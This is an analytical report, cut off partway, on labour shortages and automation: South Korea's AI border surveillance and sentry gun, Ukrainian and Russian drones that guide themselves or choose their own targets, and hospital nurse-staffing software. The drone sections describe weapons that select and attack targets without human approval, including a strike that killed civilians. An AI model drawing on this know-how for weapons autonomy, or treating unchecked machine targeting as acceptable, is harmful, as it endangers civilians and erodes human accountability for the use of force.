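The border with North Korea runs for about 250 kilometers through a demilitarized zone four kilometers wide. Soldiers guard a continuous fence along the zone's southern edge from a line of positions called the General Outpost (GOP). On April 7, 2026, Defense Minister Ahn Gyu-baek announced that AI-based surveillance would allow the military to reduce these guards from about 22,000 to 6,000, in phases, with a target date of 2040 (TASS, *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage*).

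Ahn said that it was "physically impossible" to keep hundreds of thousands of troops standing along the fence. That is a fair description of the army's future, but it does not explain why the plan leaves only 6,000 guards. If the number of guards fell in proportion to the number of 20-year-old men, about 13,700 would remain in 2040. By this simple measure, the decline in young men accounts for roughly half of the planned cut of 16,000.

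The other half reflects a choice about what soldiers should do. Brigades from the front-line divisions now take turns guarding the fence. *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (Hwang, 2026) describes a plan for dedicated units to take over so that the combat brigades can concentrate on training. The first two units will start work in October 2027, and the army intends to assess them before creating larger ones. The army may well be right that soldiers are worth more training for battle than watching a fence, but it could reach the same conclusion even if it had plenty of soldiers.

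### Which steps go to machines

Guarding a fence consists of several steps, and the plan affects each one differently.

| Step | With the present system | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Detect movement | Fence sensors, cameras and soldiers | Mostly sensors and cameras |
| Classify it | Soldiers watching screens | AI, with soldiers checking at least some of its results |
| Raise the alarm | Sensors alert a control room, and soldiers report to commanders | AI alerts soldiers and shares data with commanders |
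| Send a team | Commanders decide | Commanders decide, with fewer people to send |
| Open fire | Soldiers decide | No announced transfer to machines |

The second step contains most of the judgment that would pass from soldiers to software. According to *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* (Hwang, 2026), the new systems would identify possible threats, track their movement and predict when they will arrive. Ahn's announcement left open whether the software may discard an alarm before a soldier sees it. If so, the software would in effect be deciding not to send a team.

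A planning document by South Korea's Ministry of National Defense (2022) set out three stages for military AI as a whole: machines that recognize things by 2023, machines that also judge by 2027, and machines that also decide from 2028. It put border guarding in the first stage and command and control in the last. The schedule was optimistic, since the army still has no AI border system that passes its tests. Lee (2026) reported in *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화…연내 국방인공지능법 제정* that in October 2026 the ministry was still aiming to have a defense AI law enacted by the end of the year.

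### The SGR-A1 sentry gun

South Korea had already faced the question of whether a machine should open fire. In 2006, Samsung Techwin, then the Samsung group's arms maker, unveiled the SGR-A1, a stationary machine gun with daylight and infrared cameras. Its software could detect and follow a person at a distance, demand a password and recognize the spoken answer. The army installed some of the guns in the demilitarized zone for a trial in 2010. StrategyPage's *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026) dates the country's first unmanned guard towers to about the same time.

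Early articles about the SGR-A1 described an automatic mode in which it could fire on its own, and many later discussions of "killer robots" cited it as the first weapon of its kind. In 2010 a spokesman for the manufacturer denied that the gun could fire automatically, saying that it could watch automatically but that a soldier in a control room had to give the order to fire.

Both accounts may be reasonable if the engineers were describing what the gun could do and the army was describing how it was used. A gun that can already detect, track and aim needs little more than a software change to fire without an order. Outsiders could not tell which account was right by looking at the gun, because they would have needed to inspect the software and the army's orders, neither of which was public. A soldier's approval would also be a weaker check if one person had to supervise many guns.

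The gun is weak evidence that scarcity drives armies to automate force. In 2006, South Korea had well over 600,000 troops, although its government already planned to reduce them. The gun's developers mainly argued that a machine does not get tired or bored on watch. Twenty years later, with far fewer soldiers, the ministry has proposed using AI to keep watch, not to shoot. Some Ukrainian drones, by contrast, can finish an attack without a human operator.

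### Three crossings of the sensor fence

The present fence system dates from 2011 to 2014. Soldiers in control rooms monitor its cameras and the sensors on the wire. Inquiries led by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reconstructed three crossings that embarrassed the military. All three took place on the east coast in the area of the 22nd Infantry Division, one of the two divisions that will get the first dedicated guard units.

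On the evening of November 3, 2020, a North Korean man climbed over the border fence. Soldiers saw him on a thermal camera, but the sensor on the fence did not sound an alarm because screws had come loose in a part that should have triggered it. Troops took about 14 hours to find him.

On February 16, 2021, another man swam down the coast in a diving suit, came ashore and crawled through a drainage pipe beneath the fence. Military cameras recorded him ten times, but soldiers missed the first eight appearances. Two alarms went off, but the operator was adjusting the system and took them for errors. Soldiers recognized him as an intruder about three hours after he first appeared on camera and caught him about three hours after that.

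On January 1, 2022, the man who had climbed the fence in 2020 climbed it again to return to North Korea. Three cameras recorded him five times, but the soldier watching the screens did not notice. This time the fence sensor worked, and a six-person team went to the spot but found nothing wrong. Soldiers then replayed the video, but the recorder's clock was off by about four minutes, so they watched the wrong part. They did not report the alarm to higher command. When a thermal camera detected the man inside the demilitarized zone almost three hours later, the soldiers at first assumed that he was a North Korean coming south.

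Detection failed only in 2020, and even then a second device made up for it. In the other two cases, the machines gave a correct warning and people dismissed it. Software that identified the shape on the beach as a person might have helped the operator in 2021. Better classification might also have helped in 2022, but so would an accurate clock. Extra soldiers would not necessarily have prevented either failure, since six soldiers stood at the right place in 2022 and still missed the signs. These cases all involve one person on foot, and they don't show how many crossings went undiscovered.

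### Why soldiers dismiss real alarms

Even careful soldiers find alarms hard to take seriously when real intruders are rare. On a hypothetical stretch of border, sensors might produce 200 alarms a day while one person crosses every 100 days. Over those 100 days, soldiers would receive 20,000 alarms, of which one would be genuine, assuming the sensors catch the crossing. A soldier who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.995% of the time and would miss every intruder.

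If checking an alarm on foot takes a team half an hour, four teams on duty around the clock can make 192 visits a day, almost enough to check all 200 alarms. Cutting the teams in the same proportion as the army's guards, from 22,000 to 6,000, would leave only about one. That team could make 48 visits a day, and somebody would have to dismiss the other 152 alarms from a screen.

If automatic filtering removed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, the team would receive about ten alarms a day and could easily visit them all. But only about one in 1,100 of those alarms would be genuine, so the soldiers would still have little reason to expect an intruder. The software would also filter out the alarms for one crossing in ten, and no one would see them.

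The filter looks far better than one team choosing its 48 visits at random, which would reach only 24% of real crossings, but worse than four teams, which would reach 96%. These percentages assume that a team recognizes a crossing on arrival, which the team in 2022 did not. They also leave out soldiers' ability to pick the suspicious alarms on a screen, which could make a single team much better than chance. Even so, an army that cut its teams before testing the filter would make the test easier to pass, because the filter would be compared with fewer teams.

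Real crossings are also far too rare to reveal a bad filter. At one every 100 days, ten crossings take almost three years, and the army would learn of any the software missed only if somebody noticed them another way. The army would have to test the software with soldiers posing as intruders. If 29 of them crossed under realistic conditions and the software caught every one, the army could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten such crossings. It would need more trials for snow, fog and intruders who crawl.

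### The AI fence that failed its tests

The military is trying to replace nearly the whole sensor system at a cost of 465.1 billion won, or about $310 million. The new system is supposed to distinguish people from animals and reduce false alarms, which would make the large cut in guards possible. Three companies tested their equipment in the army's 9th Division area in 2025, but none met the requirements. Both companies in a second round in 2026 exceeded the limit on false alarms, according to Jeon (2026), in *GOP 과학화경계 내년 예산 90% 잘려…51억만 사실상 ‘올스톱’*.

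The limit is an average of five false alarms a month for each 500 meters of fence, which would allow about 83 a day over 250 kilometers. The military counts only malfunctions as false alarms. It calls alarms set off by animals, wind or rain "unnecessary", reasoning that the equipment has correctly sensed something in its surroundings. This distinction may help an engineer find faulty equipment, but it takes a response team the same half hour to deal with a deer as with a loose wire, and telling people from animals was one of the main reasons for buying AI. The tests ran only from June to November, so nobody measured how the equipment performs in winter.

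This is the best evidence so far on whether Korea's shortage has lowered its safety threshold, and it is mixed. The procurement agency badly needed a system, but it rejected all the bidders twice, applying the same standard both times. It now reportedly plans to review whether the requirements or test conditions are too strict. On November 16, the National Assembly's defense committee voted to cut the program's 2027 budget from 50 billion won to about 5.1 billion, and told the agency instead to rewrite the requirements to match real conditions in the field.

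A requirement that nobody can meet may be a bad one, as US Navy officials argued about their crew sizes. The agency could justify a higher limit on false alarms if it showed that the remaining teams could respond to them all and that the system caught nearly every staged crossing. Raising the limit only because all the bidders exceeded it would be much harder to defend. Jeon reports that the new system may now arrive more than a year late. The first dedicated guard units are due in October 2027, so the army may have to decide whether to reduce their numbers while they still depend on the old sensors.

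Front-line soldiers already complain that frequent false alarms from the old sensors mean more call-outs and repairs, according to Korean press reports summarized by Li in *韩媒:战斗部队“炮比人多”,军人数量锐减令韩国担忧*. Computing power may be another obstacle. The military estimates that it needs about 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, but it has roughly 1% of that number, Asia Business Daily reported in *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them*. Security rules prevent the military from renting capacity from private cloud companies. The estimate covers all of the military's AI, though, and recognizing people on camera may require only a small part of that computing power.

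### A lone crosser and an army

A fence that reliably stops single intruders could still fail against an attack. The opinion column *Even in the AI era, a strong military is essential* (Koo, 2026) points to Israel, which relied on a sensor-lined fence around Gaza and moved many troops elsewhere before Hamas attacked in October 2023. An attacker can destroy cameras and cut communications first. The defense then depends on how quickly soldiers farther back can reach the border, and very little on how many false alarms the sensors give on an ordinary night. Koo therefore wants the army to secure routes for these troops before it removes the guards.

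Israel's experience suggests that South Korea's army should test separately whether the plan can detect individuals and whether it would still work if the sensors were lost. The failed trials covered mainly detection. Israel's experience does not show that Korea should keep 22,000 people at the fence. Thinly spread guards could not stop a large North Korean attack either, and the combat brigades behind them might fight better if they no longer had to take turns on watch.

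### Professionals, women, contractors or fewer posts

Ahn's ministry is also pursuing remedies besides AI. It wants about 50,000 professional soldiers with technical skills, some of whom would start as conscripts and stay on, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage*. A staff sergeant would earn about 40 million won a year, or $27,000. At that salary, filling all 16,000 guard positions with professionals would cost 640 billion won a year, around 1% of the 2025 defense budget. South Korea could afford that, but finding the people would be harder, since the military was already short about 21,000 professional soldiers below officer rank, out of a total shortfall of 50,000 troops.

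Women are the largest group the army has barely drawn on. They can volunteer as officers or noncommissioned officers but do not have to serve, and in 2023 the ministry denied that it was considering conscripting them. Their share of the forces rose from 6.2% in 2018 to 9% in 2022, with a target of 15.3% by 2027. In a force of 450,000, rising from 9% to the target would add about 28,000 women, considerably more than the number of guards the ministry wants to remove. Many would work away from the border, but they could free men to guard it. Conscripting women would produce far more soldiers, but it would provoke intense political opposition and only delay the effect of falling births.

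The ministry plans to hire private companies to guard more bases in the rear and to hand coastal surveillance to the Coast Guard. In Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Gyu-baek*, Ahn also describes a future force of 350,000 combat troops, with outside workers doing the remaining jobs. Each private guard at a supply depot could free a soldier for the border fence and so slow the cuts there, but the ministry seems to want these soldiers for combat units instead. Jin Hwal-min, though, a political scientist whom Siow quotes in *South Korea's birth rate battles erode its military might*, considers the lack of troops to patrol the demilitarized zone the most pressing part of the shortage.

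The army could also close posts and rely on mobile teams, which the ministry plans to use more. This would require fewer soldiers even if the AI never works well, but each team would have farther to travel. In the invented example, if a visit took an hour instead of half an hour, the one remaining team could check only 24 alarms a day instead of 48, so the army would need to filter out even more alarms.

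## Ukraine's drones: fewer operators and more machine control

Ukraine's army is short of soldiers during a war, and it increasingly uses drones and ground robots that need fewer operators and put fewer people in danger. Delays lead to more deaths, whereas South Korea's army has until 2040 to replace most of its border guards and can wait when new sensors fail their tests. However, Russian jamming would have pushed Ukraine toward drones that operate more independently even if it had plenty of soldiers.

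### How short of soldiers Ukraine is

President Volodymyr Zelensky acknowledged in 2025 that frontline brigades were at only 50 to 60% of full strength, according to *Army at a crossroads* by the Centre for Eastern Studies, a Polish research institute. Unofficially, some were at 30%. The Centre estimated that Ukraine would need 300,000 more people to fill the brigades. Ukraine was then recruiting 17,000 to 24,000 people a month, while Russia was recruiting about 30,000, RFE/RL reported. In July 2026, the military newsletter Trench Art quoted an analyst who said that Ukraine still had no fully manned brigade.

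Many of the soldiers the army lacks had joined and then left. In January 2026, the new defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, according to the Kyiv Independent. Replacing them would take eight to twelve months at the 2025 recruiting rate. By November 2025, prosecutors had opened 255,000 cases of unauthorized absence and 56,200 of desertion, although the Centre for Eastern Studies notes that some soldiers probably account for more than one case.

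The war caused this shortage, but the way the army treats its soldiers has made it worse. One soldier who left told the Kyiv Independent that the army would have had enough men if commanders had valued them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that drafting younger men could speed up losses unless the army also changes how it trains, uses and supports its people. Ukraine has also kept creating new brigades while existing ones are short of troops.

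The government is trying to make service more attractive. In June 2026, it announced fixed contracts starting at ten months and infantry pay of up to about $10,000 a month (Wilk, 2026, *Ukrainian Armed Forces pin hopes on foreign recruits*). It also wants foreigners to fill 30 to 50% of assault and infantry positions, up from 5 to 10%. Ukraine therefore has more remedies than South Korea, where low birth rates caused the shortage of conscripts, but recruits still need training before they can relieve serving soldiers.

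### Jamming and the lack of pilots

Ukraine's most common attack drones are small *first-person-view* (FPV) drones. A pilot wearing video goggles usually steers each one into its target by radio. Jammers can drown out the radio signal with noise, and one pilot can fly only one drone at a time.

Ukraine developed *machine vision*, software that recognizes and follows objects on video, mainly because jamming stopped too many drones from reaching their targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). But a developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard, identified only as Walrus, told the news site Euromaidan Press that autonomy could also greatly reduce the number of operators needed, by letting one operator strike several targets at once (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*).

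Fiber-optic drones help to separate the two motives. These drones trail a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so radio jamming does not affect them. They now make up 70% of the drones that the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). The cable solves much of the jamming problem without AI, because a pilot can control the drone until it hits its target. It does not ease the shortage, because each drone still needs a pilot.

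| Feature | Does jamming explain it? | Does a lack of people explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber-optic cable | Yes | No, because each drone still needs a pilot |
| Software that follows a chosen target | Yes, mainly | Partly, because less skilled pilots can use it |
| Automatic flight to and from the target area | Partly | Yes, because it frees the pilot during the trip |
| Several drones per pilot | No | Yes |
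| Remote-controlled ground robots | No, because jamming makes them harder to use | Yes, because they replace infantry |
| Drones that choose their own targets | Yes | Yes |

The danger to operators is another motive. A Russian unit called Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone operators. Fedorov told RBC-Ukraine in 2025 that he wanted operators to be able to fly battlefield drones from any city in the country. Long-distance control would protect them without letting the drones choose their targets, but only as long as the link works.

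### What terminal guidance does

*Terminal guidance* software steers a drone for the last few hundred meters of an attack. The operator still decides what to attack, flying the drone toward the enemy and selecting a target, such as a truck, on the video. The software then finds the truck in each new frame and steers toward it, even if jamming cuts the link to the operator.

The operator does lose the chance to reconsider. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reported in 2025 that the range at which software could recognize a target had grown from 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat (*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*). A drone flying at 20 meters per second covers 300 meters in 15 seconds and a kilometer in 50. If it locks on from a kilometer away and then loses the link,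 nobody can call off the attack for those 50 seconds, even if a soldier surrenders or a civilian car stops beside the target.

The software can also lose the target. In combat footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armored vehicle, then turned at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

Manufacturers claim large improvements in accuracy. CSIS, relying on interviews with officials and manufacturers, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, which sells guidance modules, says that automatic target lock makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective. But another Ukrainian manufacturer, cited by the Institute for the Study of War, said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on frontline drones. None of these figures comes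 from a controlled comparison, and the results probably depend a good deal on the type of drone, the weather and the target.

Even a much smaller improvement would save pilots' time. If the success rate rose from 15% to 30%, a pilot would need just over three flights on average to hit one target, instead of almost seven. CSIS also found that soldiers could learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Terminal guidance therefore eases the shortage of skilled pilots, even though it was developed mainly to counter jamming. However, half an hour of drone training does not teach a soldier to tell a legitimate target from a civilian one.

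### Drones that choose their own targets

In 2025, CSIS found no truly autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. The Institute did mention Russian drones that flew in groups of two to six and reportedly chose targets without an operator's approval. Evidence of such systems has since become much stronger.

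On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarizing an investigation by The New York Times, explains why Ukrainian experts believe the drone chose its final target. It flew with about five others, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Each contained a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, and the code on it indicated which kinds of objects the drone could recognize and attack. An operator apparently sent the drone toward the gas station, and its software then picked out something there, such as a propane tank.

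Ukrainian officials supplied this evidence, and they have an interest in publicizing Russian attacks on civilians. The reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The missing antennas are good evidence that no one was steering the drones, but a drone could also fly to preset coordinates without selecting a target itself. The evidence for autonomous targeting is therefore mostly the code. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first documented civilian deaths from such a drone.

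Ukraine has tested similar weapons. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had searched for and attacked Russian soldiers without human control two years earlier. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he said the drones hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck near Bakhmut. His account is the only evidence for these deaths, and Ukraine has not confirmed the test. Fedorov, whom Zelensky had recently dismissed as defense minister, is a stronger source. He told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had used strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses its own targets, but had not mass-produced it (Kramer 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*).

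Such drones are still far from standard. Meduza notes that machine vision has been used on a large scale only to follow targets that operators had already chosen. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. Cost is another obstacle. Andrii Chulyk, who runs the drone company Sine Engineering, estimates that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A piloted night drone with automatic target lock costs about $700.

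The line between human and machine control is also becoming harder to see. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses Bumblebee drones, which can pick out a single target within a base and work with or without a pilot, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported in October 2026. As with South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, outsiders cannot tell from the hardware how much an army lets the software decide.

Russia's use of these drones is evidence against scarcity as the main reason for handing over the choice of target. Russia was recruiting more soldiers than Ukraine, yet the best-documented deaths involve Russian drones. A drone without a radio is immune to jamming and harder to notice, and even an army with plenty of pilots would want both advantages. Three days before the attack on the gas station, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the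 new drones might evade ordinary detection systems.

### One pilot, five bombers

The shortage of people is a much better explanation for giving one pilot several drones. In September 2026, Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* described how Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, does this with heavy bombers. The bombers' targets can be 35 to 60 kilometers away, so each bomber flies for more than 25 minutes each way. Route-planning software now flies up to five of them, and one pilot connects to each for a few minutes to line up its strike.

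Suppose a bomber's trip takes 54 minutes and the strike needs the pilot's attention for four of them. A pilot flying one bomber by hand spends the other 50 minutes in transit. If software handles the transit and five bombers arrive one after another, the pilot can give each target the full four minutes and have 34 minutes left. If all five arrive together, the pilot has to split four minutes among five targets, which leaves 48 seconds for each.

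| Bombers per pilot | Attention per target if all arrive together | Attention per target if arrivals are spread over 54 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 48 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 24 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 12 seconds | 2 minutes 42 seconds |

How much judgment the pilot still exercises therefore depends on the schedule as well as the number of drones per pilot, and a mass raid is more likely to overwhelm air defenses if the bombers arrive together. The calculation is also optimistic, because it allows no time for the pilot to switch between video feeds and understand a new scene, or to deal with a bomber in trouble. A pilot with 24 seconds would probably have to accept whatever target the software or the planners had proposed, although the rules would still describe the pilot as the one who decides.

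Autonomous reconnaissance poses less of a problem because it saves labor without letting software decide whom to attack. Chulyk says reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy. His company's modules let a drone fly to an observation point, stay there for 30 to 40 minutes and return, while the operator only turns the camera.

Automation can also create work. Yevhen Lesin, an officer in a Ukrainian drone brigade, warned that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and requires more people. Counting only pilots would leave out the technicians who prepare and repair the machines.

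### The robot that held a position for 45 days

In the summer of 2025, a Ukrainian ground robot with a machine gun defended an intersection for 45 days. The Third Army Corps said that no Ukrainian soldier died there and that the robot held the position "instead of infantry", according to Ukrinform's *AFU showcase ground robot holding frontline position for 45 days*. The only source for the robot's success is the corps, which had good reason to publicize it.

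A human operator about 10 kilometers away controlled the robot, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Other drones watched the area continuously and sent the operator information about targets, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). A crew serviced the robot every two days. Preparing it for battle took about four hours at first and two hours after a change of batteries, 112.ua reported.

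The robot therefore replaced the soldiers who would have been in the most danger, but it still depended on people farther back. Labor scarcity encouraged automation in this case, but people kept the discretionary judgment of when to fire.

The army plans to do this much more often. The Lowy Institute reported that Ukrainian forces have carried out more than 7,000 ground-robot missions in a single month, and that the commander of the Third Army Corps predicted units using such robots could need up to 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026. Many of these missions don't replace a soldier in a trench, so the mission count doesn't measure the reduction in infantry. The robots still need operators. DevDroid, which made the robot at the intersection, lets its machines drive themselves only across short stretches where the link fails, because cratered dirt roads are too difficult for their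 autopilots.

### Testing weapons in combat

Ukraine has a strong reason to use new weapons before it finishes testing them. If a robot would save ten soldiers' lives a month, a six-month trial away from the front would mean 60 more deaths. Russia also changes its jamming and camouflage, so equipment that passed a long trial might no longer work when it reached the front.

In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War said both sides were testing new AI drones on the battlefield. CSIS found that Ukraine was speeding up the approval and purchase of autonomous modules, although Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. As minister, Fedorov raised the share of the weapons budget spent on drones and other new technology from 60% to 90%. He also expanded a scheme that lets soldiers choose their own weapons on a website similar to Amazon. Under this scheme, soldiers can quickly stop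 ordering a drone that misses, but they cannot easily learn from the website whether the drone's software mistakes civilians for soldiers.

This reliance on battlefield trials is easiest to justify for terminal guidance. The alternative is a pilot who, by CSIS's figures, fails on 80 to 90% of flights. When the software loses its target over an empty field, the army usually wastes one cheap drone and can see the mistake on video. Systems that shoot down other drones also put few people at risk, if they can recognize friendly aircraft.

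A drone that has no radio link and chooses targets among people is much harder to test this way. After the reported test in 2024, the operators had to send other drones to find out what the first ones had hit. A mistaken attack might leave no video, and the people it harmed could not report it to the manufacturer. Combat experience could then make the software look safer than it is, because the army would see successes more often than mistakes.

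Ukraine's hurry is also weak evidence that scarcity lowers safety thresholds, because an army with enough soldiers would still want to save their lives and keep up with the enemy. A shortage adds to the pressure, since each casualty is harder to replace, but we can't tell how much more testing Ukraine would have done with full brigades.

### Survival, distinction and accountability

The main argument for Ukraine's approach is that it saves Ukrainian soldiers. Fedorov said that robots and drones "should be doing the fighting wherever possible". Kramer interviewed half a dozen ordinary soldiers who supported Fedorov's reforms. Andrew Hoskins, a researcher on war and AI at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can.

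This argument supports keeping soldiers away from the front, but it doesn't by itself support letting machines choose targets. The remote-controlled robot at the intersection kept infantry out of danger while its operator chose what to shoot. Autonomous targeting saves more Ukrainian lives only where a person can't do the job remotely, for example because jamming cuts the link, the cable is too short or there are too few pilots.

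Hoskins also considers human approval largely an illusion, because operators are under pressure to defer to a fast machine. That objection is fair when a pilot has 24 seconds per target. But an army could give its pilots more time by assigning them fewer drones or spacing out the strikes, and the weakness of a rushed check is a poor reason to remove checks altogether.

The first objection to autonomous targeting is that the laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A drone's ability to do this depends on where it flies as well as on its software. Suppose the software recognizes 90% of military vehicles and classifies 4% of civilian ones as military. At a stretch of front with 95 military vehicles and five civilian ones, the drone would select about 86 military vehicles and probably no civilian ones. On a road behind the front with five military vehicles and 95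 civilian ones, it would select four or five military vehicles and about four civilian ones. A successful test at the front would therefore be a poor reason to approve the same drone for a city such as Zaporizhzhia.

A drone that recognizes a target correctly may still be wrong to attack it. A wounded or surrendering soldier may look much like one who is still fighting, and a legitimate target may be too close to a crowd. Gerald Mako argues in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the law requires human judgment on such questions. He also warns that responsibility becomes less clear when a machine chooses. The engineer, the manufacturer, the commander and the state could blame one another, and a drone without a data link might leave investigators no record of what happened.

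Supporters could reply that frightened and exhausted soldiers also kill civilians and that software might eventually make fewer mistakes. That may well be true, but an army would have to show it with tests that include civilians, surrendering soldiers and damaged vehicles. The founder of one German company told Euromaidan Press that software was more than 80% certain about images of Russian equipment. That figure is not enough evidence, because a certainty score is the software's own estimate and may be wrong about unfamiliar scenes.

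In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), Amy McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting entirely. So far, this has happened in only a small share of attacks. But each side's use of autonomous weapons gives the other a reason to use them too, whether or not it is short of soldiers.

### Ukraine's rules and the UN talks

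According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine's defense ministry formally prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage, but the country has no official framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Fedorov's account of the strikes in Crimea is hard to reconcile with the prohibition unless the ministry exempts tests. Such an exemption would remove much of the protection, because a test that attacks real targets is also a use of the weapon.

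Ukraine has also supported UN resolutions that emphasize the human role in the use of force. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 countries in favor of binding rules.

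The conference ended on November 20 without agreeing to negotiate a new treaty protocol. Its members decided that experts should continue drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether to make them binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so even a large majority cannot impose a protocol on countries that object. Mako names the United States, China and Russia as the main powers that resist new binding rules. The existing laws of war apply to every attack in Ukraine, but they do not specifically limit how much of target selection an army may leave to software.

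## Nursing in American hospitals: software that rates patients and sets staffing

Americans disagree about whether their country is short of nurses, whereas Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is not in dispute. Technology companies and federal officials have presented AI as an answer to a nursing shortage. Whether hospitals could find more nurses affects whether their software should have to perform as well as a well-staffed ward or only as well as an overloaded one.

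The federal Health Resources and Services Administration's *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (2025) puts the national shortage of registered nurses at 8% in 2028, or about 267,000 full-time posts, and at 3% in 2038. The shortage varies widely by place. In 2028, areas outside cities are expected to lack 24% of the nurses they need, compared with 5% in metropolitan areas. In 2038, California would be 22% short, while Wyoming would have 79% more nurses than it needs.

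The shortage seems to be easing. HRSA (2024) had projected a 10% shortage for 2026. HRSA's *State of US Health Care Workforce 2025* (2025) reports that the number of registered nurses grew by 9.4% between 2020 and 2024. The *Nursing Shortage factsheet* from AACN, the association of American nursing schools, cites an industry report that 8.6% of acute care nursing posts are vacant, down from 9.6% in 2024.

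National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, denies that there is a shortage of nurses. Its *There is No Nurse Shortage* (2026) points out that 4.91 million people hold active registered-nurse licenses but only 3.76 million work as registered nurses. The union blames hospitals for driving nurses away. It cites a survey of more than 4,000 nurses who had left hospital jobs within the past five years, in which 65% said adequate staffing would make them more likely to return.

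The figure of 1.15 million overstates the reserve. It includes several hundred thousand nurse practitioners, who can diagnose and prescribe. They hold registered-nurse licenses, but federal statisticians count them as a separate occupation. Other license holders are teachers, managers or retirees. Still, if about a quarter of the 1.15 million came back, they would close the shortage HRSA projects for 2028. HRSA assumes that nurses will keep leaving at past rates, but the union argues that hospitals could lower those rates by improving conditions.

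The two sides disagree less than the union's title suggests. The union describes "a shortage of nurses willing to care for patients" in unsafe conditions, which is a labor shortage whose cause hospitals can influence. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, also call the shortage a myth and note that health care leads American job growth. But a growing workforce can be too small if demand grows faster. Conditions may also be getting worse. In a survey summarized in an Advisory Board news briefing (2026), 43% of nurses said they were likely to leave bedside work within a year, up from 38% in 2025, though many nurses who say this end up staying.

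### Patients per nurse and deaths

Linda Aiken and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania did the best-known research on how understaffing affects patients. In 2002, they compared 168 Pennsylvania hospitals and found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds that a surgical patient would die within 30 days. At that rate, eight patients per nurse instead of four would mean about 31% higher odds. But hospitals with more nurses may also have better surgeons and equipment, so the comparison could not prove that staffing caused the difference.

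Queensland, Australia, provided a better test in 2016, when it set minimum staffing ratios in 27 public hospitals but not in 28 others. Matthew McHugh, Aiken and colleagues reported in 2021 that the odds of death then fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios but not in the others. Each one-patient reduction in the number of patients per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death.

National Nurses United cites a 2026 study of 132 Pennsylvania hospitals, where the average nurse on a general medical or surgical ward now has 6.0 patients, up from 5.7 before the pandemic. By Aiken's estimate, the extra 0.3 patients would raise the odds of death by about 2%. Software could therefore lead to more deaths if it underestimates a ward's staffing needs by even a fraction of a nurse.

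### How acuity software sets staffing

*Acuity* means how ill patients are and how much nursing they need. Rating it by hand is a frequent administrative task for ward staff, as Meredith, Saville and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data*. Newer software takes the information from the electronic record instead, which itself saves labor.

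The version sold by Epic, a leading supplier of hospital records software, uses nurses' notes and doctors' orders. It awards points for medications, wounds, drains, admissions and other kinds of care, according to *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record–Generated Work Intensity Scores and Nurse Perceptions* (Womack, Warren and colleagues, 2021). The software totals each patient's points, then adds the totals for all of a nurse's patients to get that nurse's workload score. The points have no unit and no maximum.

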